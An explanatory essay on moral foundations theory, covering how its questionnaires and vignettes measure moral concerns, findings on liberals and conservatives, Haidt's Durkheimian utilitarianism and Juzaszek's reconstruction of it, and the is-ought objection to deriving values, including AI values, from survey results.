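# Moral foundations theory as a description of human morality and as a standard for AI values

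## Moral foundations theory and what its scores measure

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology theory that human morality draws on several distinct concerns, including care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to a group, respect for authority and a sense of purity, and that people and cultures give these concerns different weights. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain moral variation across cultures. Haidt, Jesse Graham and others then built questionnaires for it and applied it to American politics, which made it famous. More recently, AI researchers have used the same questionnaires to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots) with people, to give models a moral character, and to test models for political bias.

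### Four claims about the moral mind

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) summarize the theory in four claims and accept that it would have to be abandoned if psychologists disproved any one of them.

The first is nativism, the claim that people are born with a "first draft" of a moral mind. Innate here means "organized in advance of experience", which is weaker than hardwired. The model case is an experiment by Mineka and Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. A single video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake made them afraid of it, but a video of an adult afraid of plastic flowers had no effect. Graham and colleagues think that children are similarly prepared for some moral lessons, so that it is easy to teach them revenge and hard to teach them to love their enemies. This is an argument by analogy, and the direct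 evidence is less complete. In 2013 they could cite infant studies for care, fairness and loyalty but not for authority, and for sanctity they had neither infant studies nor evidence of precursors in other primates.

The second claim, cultural learning, is that growing up in a particular society changes the moral tendencies people are born with. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders and guests from early childhood, and as an adult she will bow to a respected politician without thinking. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and is more likely to develop anti-authoritarian values. According to the theory, both started with the same readiness to learn about rank. A society that shows little sign of some foundation therefore does not refute the theory, since the culture may have suppressed it.

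The theory is also intuitionist. It holds that moral judgments mostly begin as quick feelings of approval or disapproval, and that reasoning follows, largely so that people can defend to others what they already feel. This makes measurement awkward, because most of the evidence for the theory comes from questionnaires that people answer without time pressure.

The last claim is pluralism, which holds that our ancestors faced many recurring social problems and evolved a separate response to each. Monists disagree. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that all virtue comes down to justice, and Kurt Gray argues that every moral judgment is ultimately a perception of harm. Graham and colleagues claim only that there is more than one foundation, not that they know how many. They offer five criteria for identifying one. People should condemn violations even when they aren't directly affected, and their reactions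 should be automatic and emotional. The concern should appear in most cultures, there should be signs that it is innate, and there should be an evolutionary account of why it arose.

### The foundations

The original list has five entries, and Haidt later suggested a sixth.

- Care is concern about suffering, and on the theory it grew out of parents' responses to distress in their own children. Anger at someone who kicks a dog is an example.
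- Fairness is concern about cheating and cooperation. People feel it when a colleague lies about the hours she has worked.
- Loyalty means standing by one's group, whether that is a family, a team or a country. A fan who publicly bets against his own team offends against it.
- Authority covers respect for legitimate rank and tradition, and also the duties of those at the top. A student who makes a rude gesture at a teacher violates it.
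- Sanctity, or purity, is concern about contamination and degradation, with roots in disgust and the avoidance of disease. An example is a man who cooks and eats his own dog after it has died of natural causes: nobody suffers, and many people still think it wrong.
- Liberty, the later candidate, is resentment of domination. A husband who forces his wife to change her religion is a case.

Older papers use the names harm, ingroup and purity for care, loyalty and sanctity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, sorted the original five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together and tie people to roles and duties. A foundation profile is the set of scores that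 shows how much weight a person or group gives to each foundation.

### From thirty ratings to a profile

Graham and colleagues write that "We cannot measure moral foundations directly". Researchers instead ask adults about their moral views, which have been shaped by their culture, and estimate how far those views draw on each kind of concern. "Scored high on loyalty" is shorthand for this indirect estimate.

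Researchers usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). The standard version, the MFQ-30, was published in a journal in 2011 and revised as the MFQ-2 in 2023. An earlier self-scoring form, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (July 2008), has two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant fifteen considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The considerations include whether someone was cruel and whether someone showed a lack of loyalty. In the second half, they rate fifteen statements, such as that chastity is an important and valuable virtue, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each half has three items for each foundation. Two further questions, which do not count towards any score, check whether respondents are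 paying attention. One asks whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong.

Here is one respondent's care score. She rates the relevance of three things: whether someone suffered emotionally (4), whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person (3), and whether someone was cruel (5). She then gives her agreement with three statements: that compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue (4), that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person could do (5), and that it can never be right to kill a human being (1). Her score is

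4 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 22

out of a possible 30. Many researchers divide by six and would report 3.67. The form gives the averages of politically moderate Americans for comparison: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity. So she sits a little above the moderate average on care.

That number doesn't show how she answered each item. Another respondent might give 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 to the same six items and also score 22, though he holds that killing is never right and she rejects that view. The MFQ also never makes respondents choose between foundations. Someone who scores 25 on both care and loyalty has shown that both matter to them, but not which they would put first if they had to hurt a stranger to protect their brother. Other tools do measure such priorities, including a rapid task in which people judge which of two violations, each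 of a different foundation, is worse. "Weight", the usual word for what a profile shows, therefore means how strongly a person endorses each foundation, not how much of one they would give up for another.

Studies also differ in how they code answers and which items they include. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of relations between groups, coded answers from 1 to 6 instead of the usual 0 to 5. It reported averages of 4.60 for the individualizing foundations and 3.28 for the binding ones, which are 3.60 and 2.28 on the usual scale. Comparing the published averages directly with ordinary MFQ-30 scores would therefore overstate moral concern by one point. The MFQ-30 does not measure liberty, so researchers who want to measure it have to add items. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* added six items about economic and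 government liberty and three about lifestyle liberty.

The two halves of the questionnaire also measure slightly different things. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 respondents. A statistical model fitted the answers much better when it accounted for the type of item, relevance rating or agreement rating, as well as the foundations. People's answers therefore differ partly because of how they respond to each type of question, regardless of its moral content, and an MFQ score adds the two types together.

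### Judging acts instead of principles

The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) are 132 single-sentence scenarios that begin "You see". Except for the controls, each describes someone violating one foundation and, as far as possible, no other. In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much better looking than he is. Respondents rate how wrong the act is, from not at all wrong (0) to extremely wrong (4). The designers kept a vignette only if at least 60% of respondents picked the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong and fewer than 20% picked any other single foundation. The set covers liberty, and its controls are odd but innocent acts, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

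The MFQ measures which principles a person endorses, and the MFV measure how she judges particular acts by other people. The answers are related, but not closely. Among roughly 400 respondents who took both and passed the attention checks, each MFQ scale was the best predictor of responses to the matching vignettes, with standardized coefficients between .24 and .47 (0 means no relation, and values near 1 or −1 mean a very strong one). The two also differed a little in how they related to politics. Conservatives scored lower than liberals on fairness in the MFQ, but ideology made no clear difference on the fairness vignettes, which are mostly about cheating and free riding.

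Even the order of the foundations can change between instruments. Sanctity has the lowest average among moderate Americans on the MFQ-30, but when the designers first tested the vignettes, sanctity violations received the harshest average rating (2.8) and loyalty violations the mildest (2.0). This is probably because the sanctity vignettes include incest, and ratings of wrongness depend on how bad the described acts are. Neither instrument can therefore establish that people care least about sanctity. Comparisons between people who answered the same items are much more reliable than comparisons between foundations.

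### What liberals and conservatives report

The theory became well known for those between-person comparisons. Graham, Haidt and Nosek predicted that American liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations. They tested this in four studies, none of which used the MFQ-30.

In the first study, 1,613 adults from a research website, Project Implicit, rated how relevant fifteen considerations were to their moral judgments. More conservative participants rated care and fairness lower and loyalty, authority and sanctity higher. Political identity still predicted all five ratings after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and income, though the effects were moderate (.25 on average). The pattern looked the same in the United States, Britain and a mixed group from other countries.

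The second study, with 2,212 people in the United States, added concrete statements to agree or disagree with. The political gaps were wider on these statements, with coefficients for conservatism of −.32 for care, −.43 for fairness, .67 for loyalty, .62 for authority and .57 for sanctity. For loyalty, the format of the question made a large difference, since the same people's relevance ratings gave a coefficient of only .11. Answers to the four loyalty statements were also barely consistent with one another, so the .67 deserves some caution. The statements' Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far answers to the items of a scale rise and fall together, was .24, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

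For the third study, visitors to the website YourMorals.org chose how much they would have to be paid to do various unpleasant things, from kicking a dog in the head to slapping their father in a comedy sketch (with his permission). The options ranged from doing it for free to a million dollars to never doing it. Among the 6,619 who placed themselves on the liberal–conservative scale, conservatives required much more money than liberals to violate a binding foundation. The results fit the prediction for care and fairness less well. After controlling for religious attendance and other background factors, Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that conservatives were very slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate those foundations too. They suggest that conservatives dislike trading away moral rules of any kind, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

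The fourth study counted words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons instead of using questionnaires. The raw counts matched the prediction for four foundations but contradicted it for loyalty, because the liberal Unitarians used words such as "group" and "nation" more often than the Baptists did. The loyalty result matched the prediction only after raters read the most influential words in context and found that Unitarians often used them to reject group loyalty. This is the least reliable of the four findings. In a later large-scale replication, only about 30% of the results held up, and the effects were around 38 times smaller.

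The survey findings have held up better. Graham and colleagues report the same pattern in a representative sample of US citizens and among volunteers from 11 world regions. The representative sample matters because the first three original studies used volunteers, whose averages could not represent the American public. The pattern is easy to overstate, however. People across the whole political spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant, liberals on average did not rate the binding concerns as irrelevant, and the sharpest contrasts came from people at the political extremes. The studies also could not show whether moral concerns lead people to a political side or the other way round.

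### Describing a concern and endorsing it

All of this is evidence for descriptive pluralism, the claim that people hold several distinct kinds of moral concern. Philosophers usually use "value pluralism" to mean something else. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum 2023) defines it as the thesis that there are several fundamental values rather than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes it as a claim about what value is like, which does not imply that all value systems are equally true. The version relevant to conduct is normative pluralism, the claim that several distinct kinds of value bear on what we ought to do.

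Either kind of pluralism can be true without the other. A utilitarian who thinks only welfare matters can accept every result above. She can agree that people moralize purity and hold that purity is worth protecting only to the extent that it makes lives go better. Monist utilitarians treat friendship and knowledge the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Conversely, even if Gray is right that people judge acts wrong only when they see harm in them, loyalty might still be a real and separate reason for action that human psychology tracks badly. A normative pluralist also need not adopt the psychologists' list. Friendship is a standard example of a value in philosophy but is not a moral foundation, and many pluralist philosophers would leave sanctity out.

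Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative" at the outset. The psychologist John Jost had objected that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could lend respectability to jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice. In reply, Graham and colleagues concede that some of their earlier writings blurred the line between descriptive and normative claims. The five criteria for a foundation do not require the concern to be a good one. Graham, Haidt and Nosek say that the binding foundations can motivate horrific behavior, and that reciprocity underlies blood feuds as well as justice.

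One item from the MFQ-30 shows how much can slip by unnoticed. It asks whether people should be loyal to family members even when they have done something wrong. Suppose that most people in some country agree. Three quite different statements are now in the air:

1. People in this country care about family loyalty, even towards wrongdoers.
2. Family loyalty really is a reason to stand by a brother who has stolen money.
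3. A chatbot that advises the brother's sister should give family loyalty as much weight as people in this country do.

A good survey can establish what people care about, but not, on its own, whether they are right to care about it. Neither answer settles how a chatbot should handle those concerns. Someone might think that family loyalty binds the sister and still want an adviser with no family, and with millions of users who disagree with one another, to handle it differently. Someone else might think the public is wrong about loyalty and yet want widely used AI systems to reflect the public's values, because the alternative is to let a company choose. Foundation scores are evidence about human concerns. Anyone who uses them to argue for what is right, or for what an AI system should value, has to explain what further premises support that conclusion.

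## Haidt's case for taking all the foundations seriously

Haidt presents his psychology as purely descriptive, but since 2007 he has also argued, at first with Graham, that the research should change how liberals think about loyalty, authority and sanctity. He later argued that it should also change how governments make law.

### From understanding conservatives to judging societies

In the earliest version of the case, *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) asked very little of their readers, who were researchers studying social justice. To check what that field counted as moral, they had two coders read four years of abstracts from *Social Justice Research*, the journal that published their paper. The coders found that 78% of the articles dealt with fairness and 65% with care, but only a third dealt with authority and a single article touched on purity. Articles that discussed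 loyalty usually treated it as a source of prejudice.

Haidt and Graham thought this was bad science, because it left out much of what people moralize, and bad politics, because activists cannot persuade voters whose motives they misunderstand. Neither complaint implies that loyalty or purity is worth anything. Haidt and Graham even say that journals should not start praising ingroup favoritism and inequalities of power. A reader who thinks the binding foundations are worthless could accept all of this and listen to conservatives only to win elections.

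In discussing same-sex marriage, they draw on the historian Jerry Muller to set out the conservative view that an institution that has lasted for centuries has probably met some human need, perhaps one that nobody can name. They call this reasoning "practical and ultimately utilitarian" and conclude that old institutions deserve the benefit of the doubt. They still side with the reformers. They accept that same-sex marriage would be a real change to an ancient institution, but argue that it would strengthen marriage because gay people are as good at parenting and citizenship as anyone else. On this view, authority and tradition deserve consideration, but evidence about consequences can outweigh them.

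The theory behind that presumption comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who worried about what happens to people when old rules no longer fit their society and new ones have not yet formed. In *Morality*, Haidt (2008) contrasts two nineteenth-century stories about modernity, one celebrating the liberation of individuals and the other mourning the loss of community and moral authority. Haidt and Graham (2009) take the second story seriously in *Planet of the Durkheimians*, which Haidt, on the *Political Psychology* page of his website, calls the piece he is most proud of. They argue that people who defend the existing order often have a moral motive, which is to protect groups, as well as constraints that are "often (though not always) beneficial for individuals". They also say outright that we should judge moral systems by the quality of the worlds they lead to.

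Edge's *Jonathan Haidt and the Moral Matrix* (2011) quotes Haidt's description of a Durkheimian society, which puts self-control above self-expression, duty above rights, and loyalty to one's own groups above concern for outsiders. Such a society would not please everyone, so anyone defending these priorities has to show that they do enough good to make up for the burdens they place on outsiders and people who want to live differently.

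### The argument in steps

Haidt makes that case most fully in *The Righteous Mind* (2012). Its twelfth chapter, *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, applies what he calls Durkheimian utilitarianism. This view judges a policy by how far it advances the overall good of a society, but accepts that people need "healthy hives" to flourish. The hive metaphor is part of his description of human nature as 90 percent chimp and 10 percent bee, meaning that people are mostly self-interested but can also lose themselves in a group. He thinks they do badly without such a group.

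The argument can be laid out like this:

1. People need cohesive groups in order to flourish.
2. Binding norms, meaning shared expectations of loyalty, respect for authority and reverence for what the group holds sacred, sustain cohesion and trust.
3. Laws and public policies should produce the greatest total good.
4. So, other things being equal, laws and public policies should protect what sustains those norms.

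Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims. Step 3 is the normative premise that lets those facts support a conclusion about policy. Haidt doesn't derive this premise from psychology. He says only that he sees no compelling alternative to utilitarianism for making laws in Western democracies with some moral diversity. Step 4 needs its qualification because a norm can hold a group together and still do more harm than good.

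None of these steps uses foundation scores. The argument would be just as strong in a country where nobody agreed with the loyalty items on the MFQ, as long as loyalty norms would do people good there. Moral foundations theory does provide some support for step 2. If children come prepared to learn loyalty and deference, norms that draw on those tendencies should be easier to teach and maintain than norms that go against them.

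Haidt builds this idea into his concept of moral capital, the resources that sustain a moral community. Social capital refers to ties and trust between people. Moral capital also includes the values, customs and institutions that fit human psychology well enough to keep selfishness in check. He illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about communes, each founded by twenty-five adults who know, like and trust one another, so that all start with the same social capital. Haidt says a commune that values self-expression and tolerance might recruit more easily, but one that values conformity and loyalty would be more likely to last because its members could restrain free riders.

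Haidt also claims that conservatives, whose morality draws on more foundations, can detect threats to moral capital that liberals cannot perceive. The chapter's closest thing to evidence for this is a study in which more than two thousand American visitors to a website filled out the MFQ as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Moderates and conservatives predicted the other side's answers best, and people who called themselves very liberal did worst. The study is good evidence that liberals misjudge conservatives, but little evidence about who is better at foreseeing the effects of a reform, since the participants were predicting questionnaire answers. The largest errors came from liberals who underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness, which aren't binding foundations.

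### A standard for laws, not for private lives

Durkheimian utilitarianism is narrower than its name suggests, because Haidt addresses it to legislators and officials. He writes in *The Righteous Mind* that he doesn't know which ethical theory is best for individuals in their private lives, and he denies that individuals have a duty to produce the greatest total benefit.

He also specifies, in a note to the book, that he means rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian looks for the system of rules that would do the most good over the long run, rather than for the best action on each occasion, as an act utilitarian would. Durkheimian utilitarianism doesn't settle whether the sister in the earlier example should report her brother for stealing money, but it could help a parliament decide whether courts may force people to testify against close relatives. An exemption would let some thieves go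 free, but it might also protect trust within families, and a rule utilitarian would compare the two effects across all the cases that the rule covers.

Haidt's standard sometimes favors liberals. His clearest success story is the removal of lead from gasoline, which he counts as a point for them. By 1973, American cars were putting 200,000 tons of lead into the air each year, and the chemical industry had blocked a ban for decades. He cites studies suggesting that the phaseout may account for up to half of the otherwise unexplained fall in crime in the 1990s. In his view, this one regulation saved lives, IQ points, money and moral capital. He credits libertarians with understanding markets, and social conservatives with seeing that reformers can hurt the people they want to help if they damage the groups those people belong to. He faults liberals for changing too much too quickly, and conservatives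 for overlooking some victims and failing to update institutions.

Taking all the foundations seriously therefore means checking how a reform would affect loyalty, authority and shared sacred values as well as suffering and fairness, and then judging the result by the total good. It can't mean giving each foundation equal weight in every law.

### Many goods, one total

Haidt ends the book by warning readers about moral monists, those who insist on one true morality for all people, times and places, particularly one built on a single foundation. He accepts that an organization or a subculture might thrive on one foundation, but he objects to prescribing that for every society.

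Haidt is unusual among utilitarians in calling himself a pluralist, since most utilitarians are monists. Like the anthropologist Richard Shweder and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he believes that there are many goods, that they sometimes conflict, and that societies can't be ranked on one scale by simple arithmetic. His utilitarianism and his pluralism are compatible if the "total good" that policy should promote is made up of several goods. A policy that increases one of them without reducing any other is then an improvement.

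Trouble starts when the goods conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law closing shops on Sundays would leave a town with 7 units of community life and 4 of personal freedom, and that without the law it would have 5 and 6. Let *w* be the weight on community life and 1 − *w* the weight on freedom. The totals are

with the law: 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 3*w*

without it: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*

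The law is the better option only if *w* is greater than one half. Haidt doesn't give a value for *w*, and if there is no common measure, no single value is correct. The MFQ couldn't provide one either, because it doesn't measure trade-offs. Haidt does say that nothing can eliminate the need for philosophical reflection on what makes a good society. That is sensible, but it means "produce the greatest total good" settles easy cases such as leaded gasoline and leaves many of the disputed ones to judgment.

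Haidt's pluralism also raises the suspicion that he is a relativist. In a paper with the psychologist Fredrik Bjorklund, he wrote that moral facts exist, but only with respect to a community, not as truths for any rational creature anywhere. *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, accuses the two of gross overreach in drawing philosophical conclusions like this from a psychological model of moral judgment. Haidt has kept to a similar view. The writer Sam Harris argues that science can determine what is right and wrong, as it determines truths about nature. Haidt's reply, *Why I think Sam Harris is wrong about morality*, treats moral truths as specific to cultures and dependent on human nature.

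Haidt nevertheless denies that all moral visions are equally good, or equally effective at creating humane and orderly societies. He calls corrupt countries whose rulers govern for their own benefit "failures as moral communities". Whether he can say this consistently depends on where the standard comes from. If it comes only from our own culture, a dictator from a different culture can dismiss it. If it comes from needs that all humans share, several very different societies can meet it and others can fail it, whatever their rulers believe. The second reading suits Haidt better, but it makes his argument depend heavily on step 1, the claim that people need cohesive groups to flourish.

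### What Juzaszek adds

Haidt never worked these remarks into a full theory, but Maciej Juzaszek, a legal scholar at the University of Wrocław, has tried to. In *Durkheimowska interpretacja moralizmu prawa według Jonathana Haidta* (2022), Juzaszek separates what Haidt says from his own charitable reconstruction and warns that Haidt might not recognize the result.

Juzaszek takes from Haidt the restriction to law and policy, the rule utilitarianism, the plurality of goods, and the idea that human nature has an individual side and a communal side. He adds an account of what the goods are, based on objective list theory, which holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. He uses perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing human nature, to explain why those things belong on the list. He includes the moral foundations because the individualizing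 foundations realize the individual side of human nature and the binding foundations realize the communal side. None of the foundations outranks the others, and they have no common measure, so societies may combine them differently.

Under the resulting theory, a traditional society built on sanctity and authority would have to give weight to care and fairness, even if its members were already content. Sweden and the Netherlands, which Juzaszek describes as relying mainly on individual-centered foundations, would also have to give more weight to the binding foundations.

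The reconstruction is tidier than the original, but it changes what the argument needs to prove. In the four steps above, the case for protecting binding norms rests on their effects, so evidence that they do no good would defeat it. If loyalty and sanctity are themselves part of a good life, a society that loses its sense of the sacred is worse off by definition, even if its people are as healthy, trusting and content as before. Someone who doubts the value of sanctity seems to have little reason to accept that. It is also unclear what belongs on the list. People can be loyal to terrible groups, and Haidt himself says that a cult or a fascist nation can have high moral capital. The list would have to distinguish good loyalties from bad ones, which the foundations alone can't do.

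### Does weakening binding norms make people worse off?

Juzaszek himself doubts the factual part of the argument. He compares Haidt to Patrick Devlin, a British judge who in 1959 attacked a government committee's proposal to decriminalize sex between men. Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together, that loosening it is often the first stage of disintegration, and that the state may therefore use criminal law to defend it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this was either a factual claim, for which Devlin had no convincing evidence, or a definition of a society as its morality. The definition is absurd because it implies that any change in a country's morals replaces it with a new society.

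Haidt accepts that moralities change, so Juzaszek reads him as making the factual claim and thinks Hart's objection still applies. According to Juzaszek, the only research Haidt offers on what happens when laws and policies neglect the binding foundations is one article on suicide among young people. Juzaszek also asks why the happiest societies are in Western Europe, where morality rests mainly on care and fairness. He concludes that the theory can't justify criminalizing conduct.

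The complaint about evidence is a little too harsh, because Haidt does cite research on cohesion. Most of that research, though, supports a different claim from the one he needs for his argument.

- Religion. Haidt reports the political scientist Robert Putnam's finding that religion makes Americans better neighbors and citizens, and that the active ingredient is their relationships with fellow believers. This supports the claim that people do well in close groups (step 1). It is weaker support for the claim that binding norms are what sustain them (step 2), because a choir or a union might provide similar relationships with much less reverence and obedience.
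- Diversity. In hundreds of American communities, Putnam also found that high immigration and ethnic diversity went with less trust, both between groups and within them. Haidt treats the link as causal. Even if it is, the study concerns the mix of people in a place. It doesn't test whether stronger norms of loyalty or authority would restore the trust, or at whose expense.
- Communes. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied nineteenth-century communes, and Haidt reports that belief in gods and costly religious rituals were crucial to their success. This is the closest he comes to evidence about binding norms. But a commune can survive because its members find it painful to leave, so its survival doesn't show that they were better off. The comparison between tolerant and conformist communes, described earlier, is a thought experiment and adds no data.
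- American reforms. Haidt says that welfare programs in the 1960s weakened African American families, that letting students sue their schools in the 1970s eroded teachers' authority and hurt the poor above all, and that multicultural education in the 1980s made many people more racist by stressing differences. These are the right kind of claim, since each connects a policy to a loss of cohesion and then to harm. Each also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the reform, and the chapter gives them about a sentence apiece.

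The point about happy Western European countries is suggestive but doesn't refute Haidt. Those countries are also rich, and Juzaszek doesn't try to separate the effects of wealth from those of morality. A defender of Haidt could say that they still benefit from moral capital built up in more religious times. But that reply is hard to test, because it is compatible with almost any amount of present happiness. It implies that these countries will eventually decline, and if they never do, at some point the prediction has failed.

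A better test would compare similar places where a single binding norm did and did not weaken, taking each norm in turn. It would need to measure welfare as well as trust, and include the people the norm had excluded or punished. The results could easily differ from norm to norm. Devlin wanted to keep sex between men a crime if tolerating it would weaken marriage. Haidt and Graham had much the same respect for old institutions, but predicted that letting gay couples marry would strengthen marriage.

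## The objection that facts about moral psychology cannot show what is right

Haidt's case for binding norms rests partly on a normative premise that he states openly, that laws should produce the greatest total good. Readers can also take a much shorter argument from his research, that five kinds of value matter because people rely on five moral foundations. Many philosophers would reject this argument just because it lacks a normative premise, citing the is-ought gap, the principle that purely factual premises do not establish a conclusion about what ought to be done.

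### Hume's complaint and Singer's repair

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He reports that every moral system he has read begins with claims about God or human affairs and then switches, without notice, from "is" to "ought". Hume wanted writers to give a reason for the switch, since it seemed "altogether inconceivable" to him that an "ought" could be deduced from an "is". He objected to the missing step without claiming that facts have no bearing on morality.

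The slogan "no ought from an is" is too broad. Daniel Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015) discusses a counterexample by the logician A. N. Prior. From the premise that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because any true statement implies that either it or something else is true. But nobody learns from it how to treat New Zealanders. Singer therefore restates the gap as the claim that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion, meaning one with substantive implications for what ought to be done in the situations that the premises describe.

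To prove this, Singer borrows a model of language from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Each possibility is a pair ⟨*w*, *n*⟩, where *w* is a world, which specifies every fact, and *n* is a norm, which specifies what to do in any situation. A purely factual sentence such as "snow is white" rules out some worlds but no norms. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true at every pair where its premises are true.

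Let *w* be a world in which people rely on all five foundations. Let *n*₂ be a norm that gives weight only to care and fairness, and *n*₅ a norm that gives weight to all five.

| | ⟨*w*, *n*₂⟩ | ⟨*w*, *n*₅⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on five foundations | true | true |
| Five kinds of value matter | false | true |

At ⟨*w*, *n*₂⟩ the premise is true and the conclusion false, so the short argument is invalid. Adding results from more surveys wouldn't make it valid. We could learn more about *w*, such as how strongly people in some country care about purity, but *n*₂ would be compatible with every result. The same is true of any factual premises. If the premises rule out no norms, and the conclusion is true wherever the premises are true, then someone who accepts the premises and the conclusion still hasn't ruled out any norms.

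Adding the bridge premise "Whatever people widely moralize matters" makes the argument valid, because the premise is false at the counterexample ⟨*w*, *n*₂⟩ and so rules it out. But this premise needs a defense, since people have widely moralized caste and the subordination of women.

Singer's proof covers only deductive arguments, and he accepts that looser kinds of inference would need separate treatment. Magnus and Mandle go further in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There* (2017), arguing that we can set up our rules of inference either to forbid or to allow the step from facts to norms, so the choice is practical rather than logical. This doesn't much help the short argument, because anyone who adopts the rule "if people widely moralize something, infer that it matters" has to defend it with the same reasons they would need to defend the bridge premise.

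Psychology is still relevant to ethics. In *Can Psychologists Tell Us Anything About Morality?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosophers John Doris, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich accept that facts don't strictly entail norms, but point out that nobody could decide what to do about the tobacco industry without knowing what smoking does to health. They also cite the principle that "ought" implies "can". By that principle, if people couldn't stop caring about their own group, it would be unreasonable to demand that they stop. That would excuse their loyalty without showing that others should admire it or write it into law.

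### Moore on definitions

The is-ought gap is easy to confuse with the naturalistic fallacy, which the English philosopher G. E. Moore described in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Hume's complaint is about inferences, while Moore objected to defining "good" as a natural property such as pleasure. De Zengotita (2013), in *Ethics and the Limits of Evolutionary Psychology*, explains that if "good" just meant "pleasure", then "pleasure is good" would mean the same as "pleasure is pleasure", and it plainly doesn't.

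De Zengotita applies the test to evolution. Suppose someone claims that an act is good because natural selection favored the genetic program behind both the act and our approval of it. We can still sensibly ask whether it is good to follow our genetic inclinations. De Zengotita thinks it sometimes is, as when we help a friend, and sometimes isn't, as when we kill an outsider.

If "good" did mean "approved by our evolved instincts", facts about those instincts would imply facts about goodness, which would close Hume's gap. Moore's test is a reason to doubt such definitions, but it isn't conclusive, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it is. The short argument doesn't define "good", so it can avoid Moore's fallacy and still be open to Hume's objection.

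De Zengotita criticizes both Haidt and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but his most telling quotations come from Pinker. In a 2008 magazine article, Pinker warned that the moral sense tends to make people confuse "morality per se" with purity, status and conformity. De Zengotita suspects him of assuming that real morality is roughly a matter of harm and fairness. That assumption looks more like an undeclared moral preference than a bad definition. Haidt's preference is the opposite, although he and Pinker draw on much the same psychology.

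### Two meanings of "moral"

The short argument seems stronger than it is because "moral" has both a descriptive and a normative use. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, gives a deliberately broad definition of moral judgments as evaluations of people's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. He notes that in health-conscious subcultures, people who eat cheeseburgers and milkshakes seem morally inferior to people who eat salad. Diet is a moral matter there in the descriptive sense, but few of us would conclude that eating a cheeseburger is wrong. Going from "many people treat loyalty as moral" to "loyalty matters morally" is the same step, and it seems safer only because so many of us already accept the conclusion.

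In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt argues that morality is more than harm and fairness because many people also care about liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The book's reviewer for Times Higher Education questions this inference. The argument is good if "morality" means what people treat as a moral matter, but incomplete if it means what is actually right.

The names of the foundations add to the confusion, because Haidt pairs each with a word for its violation, such as "betrayal" or "degradation", that already expresses disapproval. Singer discusses an invented verb of this sort, "to flurg", which means to do something one ought not to do in front of children. By definition, Lauren ought not to flurg when she is in front of children, but this doesn't help her decide what to do unless she already knows which acts are unsuitable. Similarly, if "betrayal" means wrongful disloyalty, then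 betrayal is wrong by definition, but we can't learn from people's strong reactions to betrayal whether a soldier who reports his unit's crimes has betrayed it.

Juzaszek, in *Haidt's Durkheimian Utilitarianism* (2022), tries to avoid the ambiguity by writing "moral foundations" for the psychological traits and "Moral Foundations" for normative values. Even so, he suggests that evolution sets the limits of our morality, because people can hardly come to value anything outside the range it gave them. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should care about everything within those limits.

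### Greene's camera

At a 2010 conference, recorded in Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*, Haidt compared the foundations to taste receptors. He told an invented story about a man who opens a restaurant that serves only sweet food, because he thinks sweetness gives diners the biggest hit of dopamine, and does terrible business. Haidt was mocking moral theories built on a single concern. The comparison is unfair to those theories, because a moral theory doesn't have to please people the way a restaurant does, and can be correct even if hardly anybody likes it.

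The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene replied at the same event. In *A New Science of Morality, Part 2* (2010), he says of Haidt's work, "Descriptively, I think Jon couldn't be any more right", but he denies that we should simply follow our moral tastes. He compares the mind to a camera. Its automatic settings are quick and work well for the pictures the manufacturer anticipated. For anything unusual, the photographer needs manual mode, which is slow and easy to get wrong but can handle new situations. Moral intuitions are like the automatic settings, and evolution, culture or personal experience can train them. Greene argues that no such training has prepared us for the problems that modern technology creates, such as global warming, or for living alongside people whose intuitions differ sharply from ours.

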